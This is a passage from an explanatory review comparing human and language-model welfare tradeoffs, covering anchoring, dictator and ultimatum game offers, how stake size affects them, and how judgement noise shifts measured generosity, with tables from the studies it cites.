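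*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested more recent models on counting the errors in a passage. When the prompt supplied a count, the answers from GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed it closely. On the paper's index of sensitivity to a misleadingly low count, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.07 and GPT-4o scored 0.75. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 scored below 0.2, but they undercounted regardless of the prompt, so their low scores are not good evidence that they resist anchors.

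Grading is closer to valuation because there is often no single correct grade. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores moved furthest, by 0.706 points, while GPT-4.1's moved by 0.67 standard deviations. The prompt also contained other information about the earlier assessment, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole shift.

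Two other experiments involve prices. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) had models negotiate with each other and measured how much worse the buyer did when the seller used an anchor. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less susceptible. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, some prompts included one or three of the user's earlier bookings. Models would pay more for a room's features if the user had previously chosen expensive rooms, and less if the user had chosen cheap ones. An opening price is a clue about what the seller will accept, and past bookings are good evidence of what a guest wants, so neither experiment tests the effect of an arbitrary number.

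The size and even the direction of the anchoring effect depend on how researchers set up the experiment. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the instructions, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presented the anchor and how the analysis treated extreme answers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement away from the anchor. A researcher could therefore run many versions cheaply and publish only those that support a particular conclusion. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their plans before collecting data.

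Earlier studies also disagree about whether better models are less susceptible to anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a comparison of 11 models in which larger and reasoning models followed anchors less, but also cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained susceptible even when told to ignore the anchor. Confidence may matter more than size. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that models can resist anchors when they are confident and follow them when they are unsure, whether or not their original answers are right. Value tradeoffs could therefore be easier to shift than factual estimates, because a model may have learned the number of fjords in Norway from its training text but has no such fact to recall about what a stranger's $75 is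 worth.

No experiment appears to have anchored a welfare tradeoff in a language model, although one may have escaped notice. Jhang used a design for factual questions that researchers could adapt. It sets the high anchor at 1.5 times the true answer and the low one at the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes the same numbers either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. This separates a meaningless pull from a reasonable use of information. The strength of the pull is

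index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the answers moved in full proportion to them. With these anchors, an index of 0.3 would mean that the answer after the high anchor was about 28% larger than the answer after the low one. A welfare tradeoff has no true answer from which to calculate the anchors, but a researcher could calculate them from the answer the model gives without an anchor. Asking about several amounts would then show whether the slope falls as it does in the worked example.

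### Equal splits in language models

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested how ten publicly downloadable language models divide money in a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they divide the money as offered, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A purely selfish Player A should therefore offer nothing.

The researchers prompted the model to advise Player A, to take the role of Player A in a game described in the third person, or to play directly against the user. The table shows the average offers implied by their regressions when they did not ask for reasons. Each model made 120 decisions in total. Changing the size of the pot made little difference.

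| Model | Advises Player A | Plays as "Player A" | Plays against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
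| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |

Some of these averages combine answers near zero with answers near half. The largest changes came from switching between advising and playing. Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to offer almost nothing but offered nearly half when it took the role itself. An adviser may have a duty to the person being advised that a player does not have, so the two answers need not conflict. Mistral Small 3.1's difference between the last two columns is harder to justify. It offered 44% when the prompt called it Player A and 16% when the other player was the user.

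Cook and colleagues fitted a formula in which α measures how much a player dislikes having more than the other person. For eight of the models, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with about 0.4 in experiments with people. They conclude that most of these models dislike inequality more than people do. But in this formula, any α above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice, because each dollar given away narrows the gap by two. Above 0.5, the fitted α depends on how tightly the answers cluster around half. The high values show that the models chose near-equal splits very regularly, which is not quite the same as caring more about equality.

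Some models' answers may also have been based on the better-known ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if B refuses, so a low offer is risky. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma 3's stated reason for offering almost nothing was that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Neither reason applies here, because A keeps the whole pot if B refuses. Both generous and selfish offers can therefore come from imperfect recall of research on a similar game.

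To make the game harder to recognise, Cook and colleagues disguised it as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoff structure was unchanged, but offers moved towards zero, and for both Llama 4 models they fell to zero. The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied less on academic research about such games. But the disguise also changed the other party from a person sharing a pot to a financial institution, and people too are less generous when the other party is more distant. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the original generosity came from recognising the game and how much from the social setting.

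Giving the models a personality had less effect. Cook and colleagues used descriptions of 60 fictional people, such as a secretary from a town in Georgia. Gemma 3's offers rose above zero, and the descriptions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in them. For each of the other six models in this test, the descriptions accounted for less than 6% of the variation. Mistral Small 3.1, in the role of an accountant, still offered 45% and cited an accountant's professional values to explain the choice.

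## The size of the stakes

In most experiments, people give a smaller share as the sums at stake grow, but the share falls far more slowly than the sums rise. Language models also respond to the stakes, but some become more generous and others less, and several do both over the same range of sums.

### Generosity, closeness and amount

Much of the human evidence comes from research on social discounting, the decline in people's generosity towards others who are less close to them. Respondents imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their dearest friend or relative at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then make a series of choices between, say, $75 for the 10th person and a falling amount for themselves, and the switch point shows how much they would give up. Jin, Pei and Ma (2017), in *Social Discounting under Risk*, give the usual formula for this amount:

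v = V / (1 + kD)

Here D is the other person's position on the list, V is the value of the reward before discounting, and k is how quickly generosity falls with distance. If V equals the amount the other person gets, dividing v by V gives the welfare tradeoff ratio, 1/(1 + kD). If k is 0.05, the ratio is 0.67 for the 10th person, 0.5 for the 20th and 0.17 for the 100th.

If k were constant, the ratio would be the same at every amount. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, found that people discount larger amounts more steeply:

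| Other person receives | k | Ratio for the 10th person | Ratio for the 20th person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| $75 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $75,000 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The ratios in the table are calculated from the formula. The fitted values of V were higher than the actual amounts, so the ratios in people's answers were also higher and may have fallen less as the sum grew. Even in the table, making the sum ten thousand times as large lowers the ratio for the 10th person by only about 40%, whereas someone with a fixed dollar cut-off would have a ratio ten thousand times smaller. On the same trend, the ratio would fall by less than 0.1 between $19 and $75, the range Delton and colleagues used.

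With delayed rewards the pattern is reversed, and people discount larger sums less steeply. The same formula describes these rewards, with the length of the delay in place of D. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes an experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money in a year would be as good as a given sum now. Their answers implied discounts of 39% for $60, 34% for $350 and 29% for $4,000.

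The fixed cost that Benhabib and colleagues estimated would produce this pattern, but a fixed reluctance to give would not explain social discounting, because it would make the ratio rise with the amount. The contrast also counts against the explanation that people simply have a habit of answering lists in a certain way, because researchers use similar lists for both kinds of discounting and such a habit should affect both in the same direction. *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs* reports that people discount larger amounts more steeply when rewards are uncertain, as they do with social rewards.

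Researchers can also lower the stakes by making payment uncertain, without changing the sums. Jin and colleagues had 59 people choose between money for themselves alone and 130 yuan each for themselves and another person. When the payment was certain, participants gave up an average of 95 yuan for the 10th person on their list. When either option had only a 50% chance of paying out, they gave up an average of 104 yuan. Jin and colleagues suggest that people facing risk become more generous to secure support from others. But the risk also halves the expected value of both options, so lower stakes could explain some of the change. The evidence is thin because the amounts differed significantly at only one of the seven positions on the list.

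Delay seems to work in a similar way. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* cites research by Yi and colleagues in which delaying both people's rewards equally shifted choices in favour of the other person. The proposed explanation is that delay reduces the value of one's own reward more than that of someone else's.

The amount at stake can change how groups compare. In *Effects of reward magnitude, alcohol and cigarette use on social discounting*, researchers randomly assigned 569 American and Japanese students to share either $150 or $1,500, or similar sums in yen. The two nationalities were equally generous with the smaller amount, but the Americans shared more of the larger one. Only the Japanese students showed a magnitude effect.

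Those students shared imaginary money, and few researchers could afford to pay out such sums. Another experiment tested whether real money changes people's choices. Forty students at Stony Brook University chose between $30 for someone they knew and amounts from $30 to nothing for themselves. Half knew that the experimenter would pay out one of their 35 choices. The fitted k was 0.052 for imaginary money and 0.065 for real money, a difference that chance could easily explain. But with only 19 usable participants per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The result supports using imaginary money in questions about $30, but gives much weaker support for using it in questions about $75,000.

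### Dividing a sum of money

In an ultimatum game, unlike in a dictator game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Bechler, Green and Myerson (2015), in *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, ran both games with online participants. The share that people offered fell as the sum grew and as the other player became more distant. Offers were consistently higher in the ultimatum game.

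The games can show whether generosity changes with the stakes, but these shares are not welfare tradeoff ratios. The simple rule for λ predicts that a dictator will give either everything or nothing, so a 25% offer does not mean that the giver has a ratio of 0.25.

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested much larger sums of real money. The researchers recruited 916 people in villages in north-east India, where wages were low enough for them to offer a sum worth about 1,600 hours' pay. Each pair of players divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410 at the time). To get enough low offers to study, the researchers pointed out in the instructions that proposers could earn the most by offering the minimum if responders cared only about money.

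Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) later gave the same task to language models, and their paper, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, lists the human averages for comparison. People offered an average of 24% when dividing 20 rupees, 17% for 200, 14% for 2,000 and 12% for 20,000. The share halved while the amount offered rose 500-fold, from about 5 rupees to 2,420. Taken individually, the first drop is clear, but the other two could be chance, partly because only 24 proposers had 20,000 rupees to divide.

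Other experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants and real money in every case. They measured the effect of higher stakes with Cohen's d, the difference between two average offers divided by their standard deviation:

| Game | Comparisons | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
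|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 13 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Dictator | 18 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.27 |

A positive d means that people offered smaller shares at higher stakes. Larney and colleagues expected a weaker effect in the ultimatum game because, although a larger sum makes a generous offer more expensive, it also gives the proposer more to lose if the responder refuses. The results fit this explanation, although the difference between the two games was not statistically significant.

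The dictator average may be small partly because the stakes varied little. In the median dictator study, the high stake was only 4.5 times the low one. Effects tended to be larger in studies with a wider range, and the fitted trend implies a d of about 0.44 for a hundredfold increase. But the only two comparisons with a hundredfold range came from one experiment, by Leibbrandt and colleagues, where d was 1.10 when participants gave money from their own pot and −0.10 when they took money from the other person's pot. Each version had only 45 participants, so the true gap could be smaller, but it suggests that the effect of stakes may depend on how the researcher presents the decision.

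Larney and colleagues treat the Indian experiment as an outlier among the ultimatum games and give it a d of 0.27, based on 126 people. The averages for all 458 proposers imply a d of about 0.8 between the smallest and largest sums. Replacing 0.27 with 0.8 would still leave the average d for ultimatum games below 0.1. The Indian experiment's instructions may help explain why it stands out. They told proposers why a responder might accept any offer, which may have reduced the fear of refusal that keeps offers up elsewhere.

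Responders provide cleaner evidence, because they do not have to guess what anyone else will do. If the offer is a share s of the pot, accepting it is worth s + λ(1 − s) under the simple rule, and refusing it is worth zero. A responder should therefore refuse when

λ < −s / (1 − s)

A responder who refuses a 20% offer must have a λ below −0.25, whether the stakes are 20 rupees or 20,000. But *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* found that responders refused the same percentage less often as the stakes rose, with refusals approaching zero. They became less willing to pay to hurt a stingy proposer, just as people in other experiments became less willing to pay to help a friend. Both changes would follow if people gave their own money more weight as the sums grew.

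*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports an experiment in which participants decided in advance what fraction of a lottery prize they would give to charity. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people in each group. The average fraction fell as the prize grew, but people still gave about 20% of €1,000. Giving everything away, the most common choice in many donation experiments, disappeared at high stakes, while the number of people giving exactly half hardly changed. Researchers could therefore miss a magnitude effect if their question attracts many equal splits.

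*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports how 200 people in seven countries used a gift of $10,000 each. On average, they spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The experiment had no comparison group that received less, so it cannot show whether people would have shared a larger fraction of a smaller gift.

### When the ratio has good reason to change

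The theory in *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs* includes the stakes among the inputs to the ratio, so a magnitude effect does not contradict it. But a ratio that rose with the stakes could also fit the theory, because including the stakes as an input does not settle the direction of the effect.

The diminishing value of money gives a more precise prediction. An extra $1,000 usually matters less to someone who already has a great deal. Suppose two friends each have $50,000, the value of money rises with the logarithm of a person's wealth, and one of them gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.5. The sum s that is as good for that person as a gain of x for the friend satisfies

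ln(1 + s/50,000) = 0.5 × ln(1 + x/50,000)

If the friend gets $75, the matching sum is about $37.50, and the measured ratio is 0.50. If the friend gets $75,000, the matching sum is about $29,060, and the ratio is 0.39. The person cares equally about the friend in both cases, but the ratio falls because the friend's gain is larger than the matching sum, so its value per dollar drops more.

That is close to the drop from 0.50 to 0.37 that Rachlin and Jones's values of k imply between $75 and $75,000. Diminishing value does not explain the drop from 0.63 to 0.50 between $7.50 and $75, since neither sum makes much difference to someone with $50,000. It could produce this drop only if people judged each sum by itself and ignored the money they already had.

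The same assumptions predict the opposite result when someone divides a pot of money. The person in the example would keep all of a $50,000 pot but give the friend $50,000 of a $200,000 pot, because the last dollars of a larger pot are worth less to the giver. In real dictator games, however, people offer smaller shares of larger sums. Diminishing value may therefore contribute to the magnitude effect in choices about a friend, but it cannot explain the results of dictator games by itself.

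People may also be willing to pay a limited amount to behave decently or avoid seeming mean. Someone who would give up $5 for that reason, plus 20 cents for every dollar the friend receives, would give up $7 for the friend to get $10 and $25 for the friend to get $100. The ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.25, though the person followed the same rule both times and may be happy to defend it. Larney and colleagues describe a related idea, that at high stakes the money becomes more salient than fairness and other social concerns.

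An anchor can also make the ratio fall, so a falling ratio alone can't distinguish a real preference from a distortion. Researchers could show people their answers at both stakes and ask whether they wanted to change either. Keeping both answers would be better evidence of a preference than immediately revising them.

### Language models and the Indian experiment

Derived exchange rates are a poor way to test whether the size of the stakes changes a language model's tradeoffs, because Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves, which give the same rate at every quantity whenever two groups share the same coefficient. Polachek and colleagues instead changed the amounts directly.

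The researchers tested ten models with two games, two levels of wealth and five sums, asking each question 150 times, for a total of 3,000 questions per model. The sums were the four from India plus 200,000 rupees, and the prompt gave the model's starting wealth as either nothing or 493 rupees. The models ran at their default temperatures and had to answer with only a number. For the ultimatum game, the researchers kept the original instructions, including the argument for offering the minimum, and added an opening sentence asking the model to respond as if it were human.

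Polachek and colleagues collected the answers between February 2025 and January 2026, so the models are no longer the latest. They call two of them GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, although the identifiers in their appendix belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table uses the paper's names for the models and shows the average percentage offered in the ultimatum game.

| Respondent | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
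|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
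| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell as a share of the sum at every step. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is that it offered close to the minimum each time. Its offers averaged about 1, 3, 6 and 20 rupees for the first four sums, compared with 5, 35, 288 and 2,420 from people. One rupee is 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.5% of 200, so the share would also fall at every step for a model that always offered one rupee. Kimi K1.5's average offers at 20 and 200 rupees were exactly 5% and 0.5%.

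Polachek and colleagues also fitted a line relating the share offered to the logarithm of the sum. For people, the share fell by 4.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the sum. No model's share fell as much. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest declines, about 2.3 points, while GPT-4's offers rose slightly. A line describes many of these answers poorly. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fitted effect was zero, but its average offer rose from 8.5% to 38.9% and then fell to 10.1%.

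A small change in the prompt could have a larger effect than the stakes. The ultimatum game prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and in a second version the researchers repeated this request near the end. The repetition gave the model no new information, but it raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered them by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among people, a thousandfold increase in the stakes had changed the average offer by only 12 points.

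The added sentence also changed how strongly Claude Opus 4.1 responded to the stakes. The model's offers fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in stakes without the sentence, almost the same as the human figure, but by only about half a point with it. A researcher who used only one of the prompts could have concluded either that the model was about as sensitive to stakes as people are or that it was barely sensitive to them, depending on the prompt.

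Wealth had no significant effect on people's offers in India. But nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees to begin with, and for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 the drop was about 15 percentage points. The diminishing value of money would suggest larger offers, since someone who already has 493 rupees should have less need for another 20.

### Dictator offers without a human baseline

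In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse the offer, so the game should give a better idea of how stakes affect a model's generosity. GPT-4 gave away between 48% and 50% at every sum, while DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. The share Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fell from 34% of 20 rupees to 17% of 200,000 rupees, with some rises in between.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of the money in all 300 runs at each of three stakes (20, 200 and 200,000 rupees). At 2,000 rupees, it gave exactly 20% in all 300 runs. No single rule about fairness or self-interest obviously explains this pattern. Repeating the question at only one stake would not have revealed the change.

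Five models, including GPT-4, generally gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise that a low ultimatum offer risks refusal. That may be right, but the ultimatum prompt also contains a much longer argument for offering the minimum than the dictator prompt does, on the grounds that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. A model that follows the suggestions in its prompt could offer less for that reason, even if it understands the rules.

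Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game, so Polachek and colleagues have no matching human results for their dictator game. The human decline of 4.6 points combines a change in generosity with a change in the fear of refusal, so it shouldn't be the standard for a model playing the dictator game, where offers can't be refused. The people also divided real money, while the models divided imaginary rupees.

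The nearest human comparison is *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013), in which 524 students answered a questionnaire about both games. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns and rose by the same multiples as the rupee sums in the model experiment. In both games, the students tended to offer smaller shares of larger sums. GPT-4's constant offer of half therefore looks unlike the average human response, but the students had a different currency and different instructions. A proper baseline would require giving people the same dictator prompt that the models received.

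### The other player's identity

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models an ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model either made the offer for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They asked for about 50 answers in each situation and discarded any that were incomplete or did not add up.

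On average across situations, four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini barely changed. The effect varied widely between situations. The table shows the change in the share offered, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in the sum. The last four columns are sums of coefficients from the researchers' most detailed regression.

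| Model | All situations | Plays against AI | Plays against person | Advises person against AI | Advises person against person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −5 | −16 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +6 | −15 | +6 | +29 | +3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13 | −12 | +1 | −50 | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −9 | +5 | −27 | −3 | +11 |
| Mistral 7B | −5 | −3 | −7 | −5 | −5 |

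DeepSeek's average decline of 5 points is close to the human figure from India, but almost all of it comes from games against another AI. When the responder was a person, as in the Indian experiment, the stakes hardly affected its offers. Only Mistral's offers fell in every situation. Some of the lines also fit badly. For example, Llama 3.2's drop of 50 points cannot continue over the whole range, because an offer cannot go below zero.

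Changing the players often affected offers more than multiplying the sum by ten. After adjusting for the stakes and for whether the model was advising someone, DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered other AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. Llama 3.3's offers were about 72 points lower when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Llama 4 Scout showed a similar difference in the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used.

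Some models offered more than half the money, with Llama 3.2 averaging 68% and Mistral 62%. Their explanations often mentioned the risk that the responder would refuse. In one reply, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to another AI so that it would be likely to accept. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these apparently altruistic offers reflect that risk. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but these offers are still poor evidence of how much it values the other player's welfare.

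Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the smallest share they would accept, which doesn't require them to guess how a responder will react. For DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2, the minimum fell by 5 to 7 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the stake. Novakova and Flegr's students also tended to accept smaller shares of larger sums. Mistral's minimum stayed near 46%, and Llama 3.3's rose by about 3 points per tenfold increase. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any share at every stake, so its minimum could hardly fall.

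## Why the measured ratio moves: imprecise judgement in people, imitation in models

People might hold a stable ratio but misjudge the amounts they apply it to, while a language model might have no ratio of its own and repeat descriptions of people's choices from its prompt or training text. Either could make the measured ratio change with the format, the anchor or the stakes, so people and models could give similar answers for different reasons.

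### Leaning on an expectation

Someone choosing quickly between $28 for themselves and $100 for a friend probably doesn't work out that the first amount is 28% of the second. They get a rough impression of the ratio, and they may also have an expectation, or prior, about what the ratio in such questions usually is. If the impression is unreliable, it makes sense to combine the two. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, applies this idea to giving. In a simplified form, the model is

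perceived ln(self/other) = w × ln(self/other) + (1 − w) × ln(expected ratio)

Here w is the weight on the actual amounts. It lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the impression gets noisier. If the noise is half as large as the spread of ratios the person expects, both measured in logarithms, w is 0.8. The model uses logarithms because people tell numbers apart by their ratio, so 10 and 20 are about as easy to distinguish as 100 and 200.

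Take a person with a true λ of 0.25 who expects a ratio of 0.1. Offered $28 or $100 for the friend, they should keep the $28, since 0.28 is more than 0.25. But with w at 0.8 the ratio looks like 0.23, so they give. They start keeping the money only when it reaches about $31, and a researcher records a λ of 0.31. In general,

measured ratio = λ × (λ / expected ratio)^((1 − w)/w)

The table gives the measured ratio for this person under different expectations.

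| Expected ratio | w = 1 (exact) | w = 0.8 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Imprecision can make the same person look more or less generous, depending on what they expect. It also exaggerates differences between people. If w is 0.8 and two people share an expectation, a twofold difference in their true ratios becomes a 2.4-fold difference in the measured ones. An expectation that pulls the answer to an exchange-rate question instead makes people look more alike, as an anchor does. Because the formula depends only on the ratio between the amounts, multiplying both by ten changes nothing, so this version of the model can't explain a magnitude effect.

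### Sums in place of amounts

Witzig tested the idea on 300 students, who each made 240 choices between money for themselves and money for another participant. One randomly selected choice was paid out. The other participant's amount ranged from €6.55 to €18.52, and the student's own amount ranged from nothing to 1.22 times as much. Half the students saw each amount as a single number, while the other half had to add it up, for example €3.12 + €1.24 for themselves against €1.58 + €4.97 for the other participant. The sums made the ratio between the payoffs harder to judge without changing the payoffs.

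Afterwards the students did a task that didn't involve altruism. They saw the same pairs of numbers, apart from the most lopsided ones, and had to say whether the first was larger than half the second. One group again saw plain numbers and the other saw sums.

| | Plain amounts | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the money for themselves | 45.2% | 42.9% |
| Ratio at which half the choices were for themselves | 0.474 | 0.528 |
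| Chose nothing for themselves over money for the other | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Chose their own amount when it was the larger | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Number task: correct answers | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Number task: said the first number was larger | 38.8% | 35.1% |

Students who saw sums responded less sharply to the payments and gave more often. Their measured ratio was about 11% higher, although Witzig had assigned them to the group at random. They did not use the extra difficulty as an excuse to be selfish. The difference also appeared in the practice rounds, so it did not take hundreds of trials to develop.

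The effect on giving is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p < 0.001 suggests. That test compares percentages over all 72,000 choices, but each student made 240 of them, and choices by the same student are not independent. A few unusually generous students in one group could account for some of the gap.

The number task is more convincing because it has right answers. The first number was larger than half the second in 40% of the questions. Combined with the error rate, this means that students who saw sums wrongly favoured the second number in about 6% of all answers and the first in only about 1.4%. Symmetric random error would cause some imbalance, because the closest ratio above the cut-off of 0.5 was 0.54 and the closest below it was 0.43. But by a rough calculation, it would split the errors less than two to one, and the actual split was more than four to one.

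Witzig concludes that students relied on an intuitive sense that the first amount would be smaller than the second. The statistical model estimated that students expected a ratio of about 0.5 in the number task, close to the average ratio of 0.44 in the questions. This expectation makes large ratios look smaller, which can reduce the number of selfish choices.

But this explanation does not account for the rise in the switching ratio from 0.474 to 0.528. By the formula above, someone who switches at about 0.47 and expects a ratio of 0.5 should switch at about the same ratio, or slightly lower, as the amounts get harder to judge. With the weights Witzig estimated for the two groups of students, 0.91 and 0.86, the students would have to expect a ratio below 0.1 to produce the whole rise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that difficulty changes measured generosity than that this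 explanation is correct.

The altruism data alone could not settle the explanation either. They were compatible with any expected ratio from about 0.5 to 1.7, and with students being unsure of their own λ instead of the amounts. Witzig had to combine both tasks to estimate the expected ratio with any precision. The combined analysis also suggested that students were less precise about their own preferences than about the numbers.

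Students who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking and numeracy had lower estimated noise, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.33. Groups with different amounts of arithmetic practice, such as American students and the Shuar, could therefore show different ratios even if they cared equally about their friends.

### What random error can explain

Two question formats can give different results even if nobody relies on an expectation. Suppose someone is indifferent between $50 for themselves and $100 for a friend. When choosing between amounts, they act as if this indifference point varied around $50 with a standard deviation of $20. When they instead name the amount for themselves that would match $100 for the friend, their answers also vary around $50, but with a standard deviation of $5. If they name less than the amount on offer, that implies they would keep the money.

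| Amount for self | Keeps it when choosing | Stated amount implies keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 31% | 2% |
| $45 | 40% | 16% |
| $50 | 50% | 50% |
| $55 | 60% | 84% |
| $60 | 69% | 98% |

A study that asked only about $55 would find this person more generous when choosing, and one that asked only about $45 would find the reverse. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, if one format is noisier than the other, the two percentages match only when the offer equals the average indifference point. Researchers rarely know that point in advance, so they should expect unequal percentages even from people with stable preferences. The theory covers any pair of options, but the data come from gambles.

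Noise can explain only so much. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cannot reverse which option a person usually favours. They also cannot reverse which option most of a group favours, provided that preferences in the group are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to how noisy each person is. The highway safety experiment does not fit this pattern, because most people chose the programme that most matching answers ranked second. Without the assumptions about the group, noise can make the percentage favouring an option differ by up to 50 points between the two ways of asking. Only 3% of the older experiments on gambles exceeded that limit by more than chance, and none of the newer ones did.

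Linking each person's choices to their own stated values gives a sharper test. Some people said a gamble was worth about the sure sum on offer, when that sum was below the average valuation. Some of them had probably stated too low a value by chance, so on average they should think the gamble is worth more than the sure sum. Fewer than half should therefore take the sum, but 55% did. This counts against stable preferences with symmetric noise, though O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the valuations were not symmetric, which could also explain the result.

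The direction of the disagreement also depended on the type of gamble. People tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations when they compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, and more cautious in valuations when the gamble had three outcomes. Random error around a stable preference does not explain this pattern. If preferences are stable, however, the estimates imply that choices contain considerably more random error than valuations, as in the example.

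This kind of noise also cannot shift an average, because errors in the two directions cancel out. It therefore does not explain well why average answers differ widely between formats such as the rating scale and the "times as bad" question about blindness.

### When options are hard to compare

Preference reversals allow a second test, because the same two options can be easy or hard to value depending on the unit. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, used pairs such as these:

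- a 19% chance of $23.50
- a 94% chance of $4.75

A 94% chance of $4.75 is worth about $4.47 on average, and so is a riskier gamble for a larger prize. Most people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Shubatt and Yang argue that options are hard to compare when they differ greatly in their features but little in overall value. The safer gamble is easy to price because it is nearly a sure sum. The riskier one is harder to price because people must weigh a much larger prize against a much smaller chance of winning it.

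The theory predicts that when people are unsure, their answers move towards the middle of the plausible range. This range runs from nothing to $23.50 for the riskier gamble, so its price rises. The range for the safer gamble runs only to $4.75, so its price stays about the same or falls.

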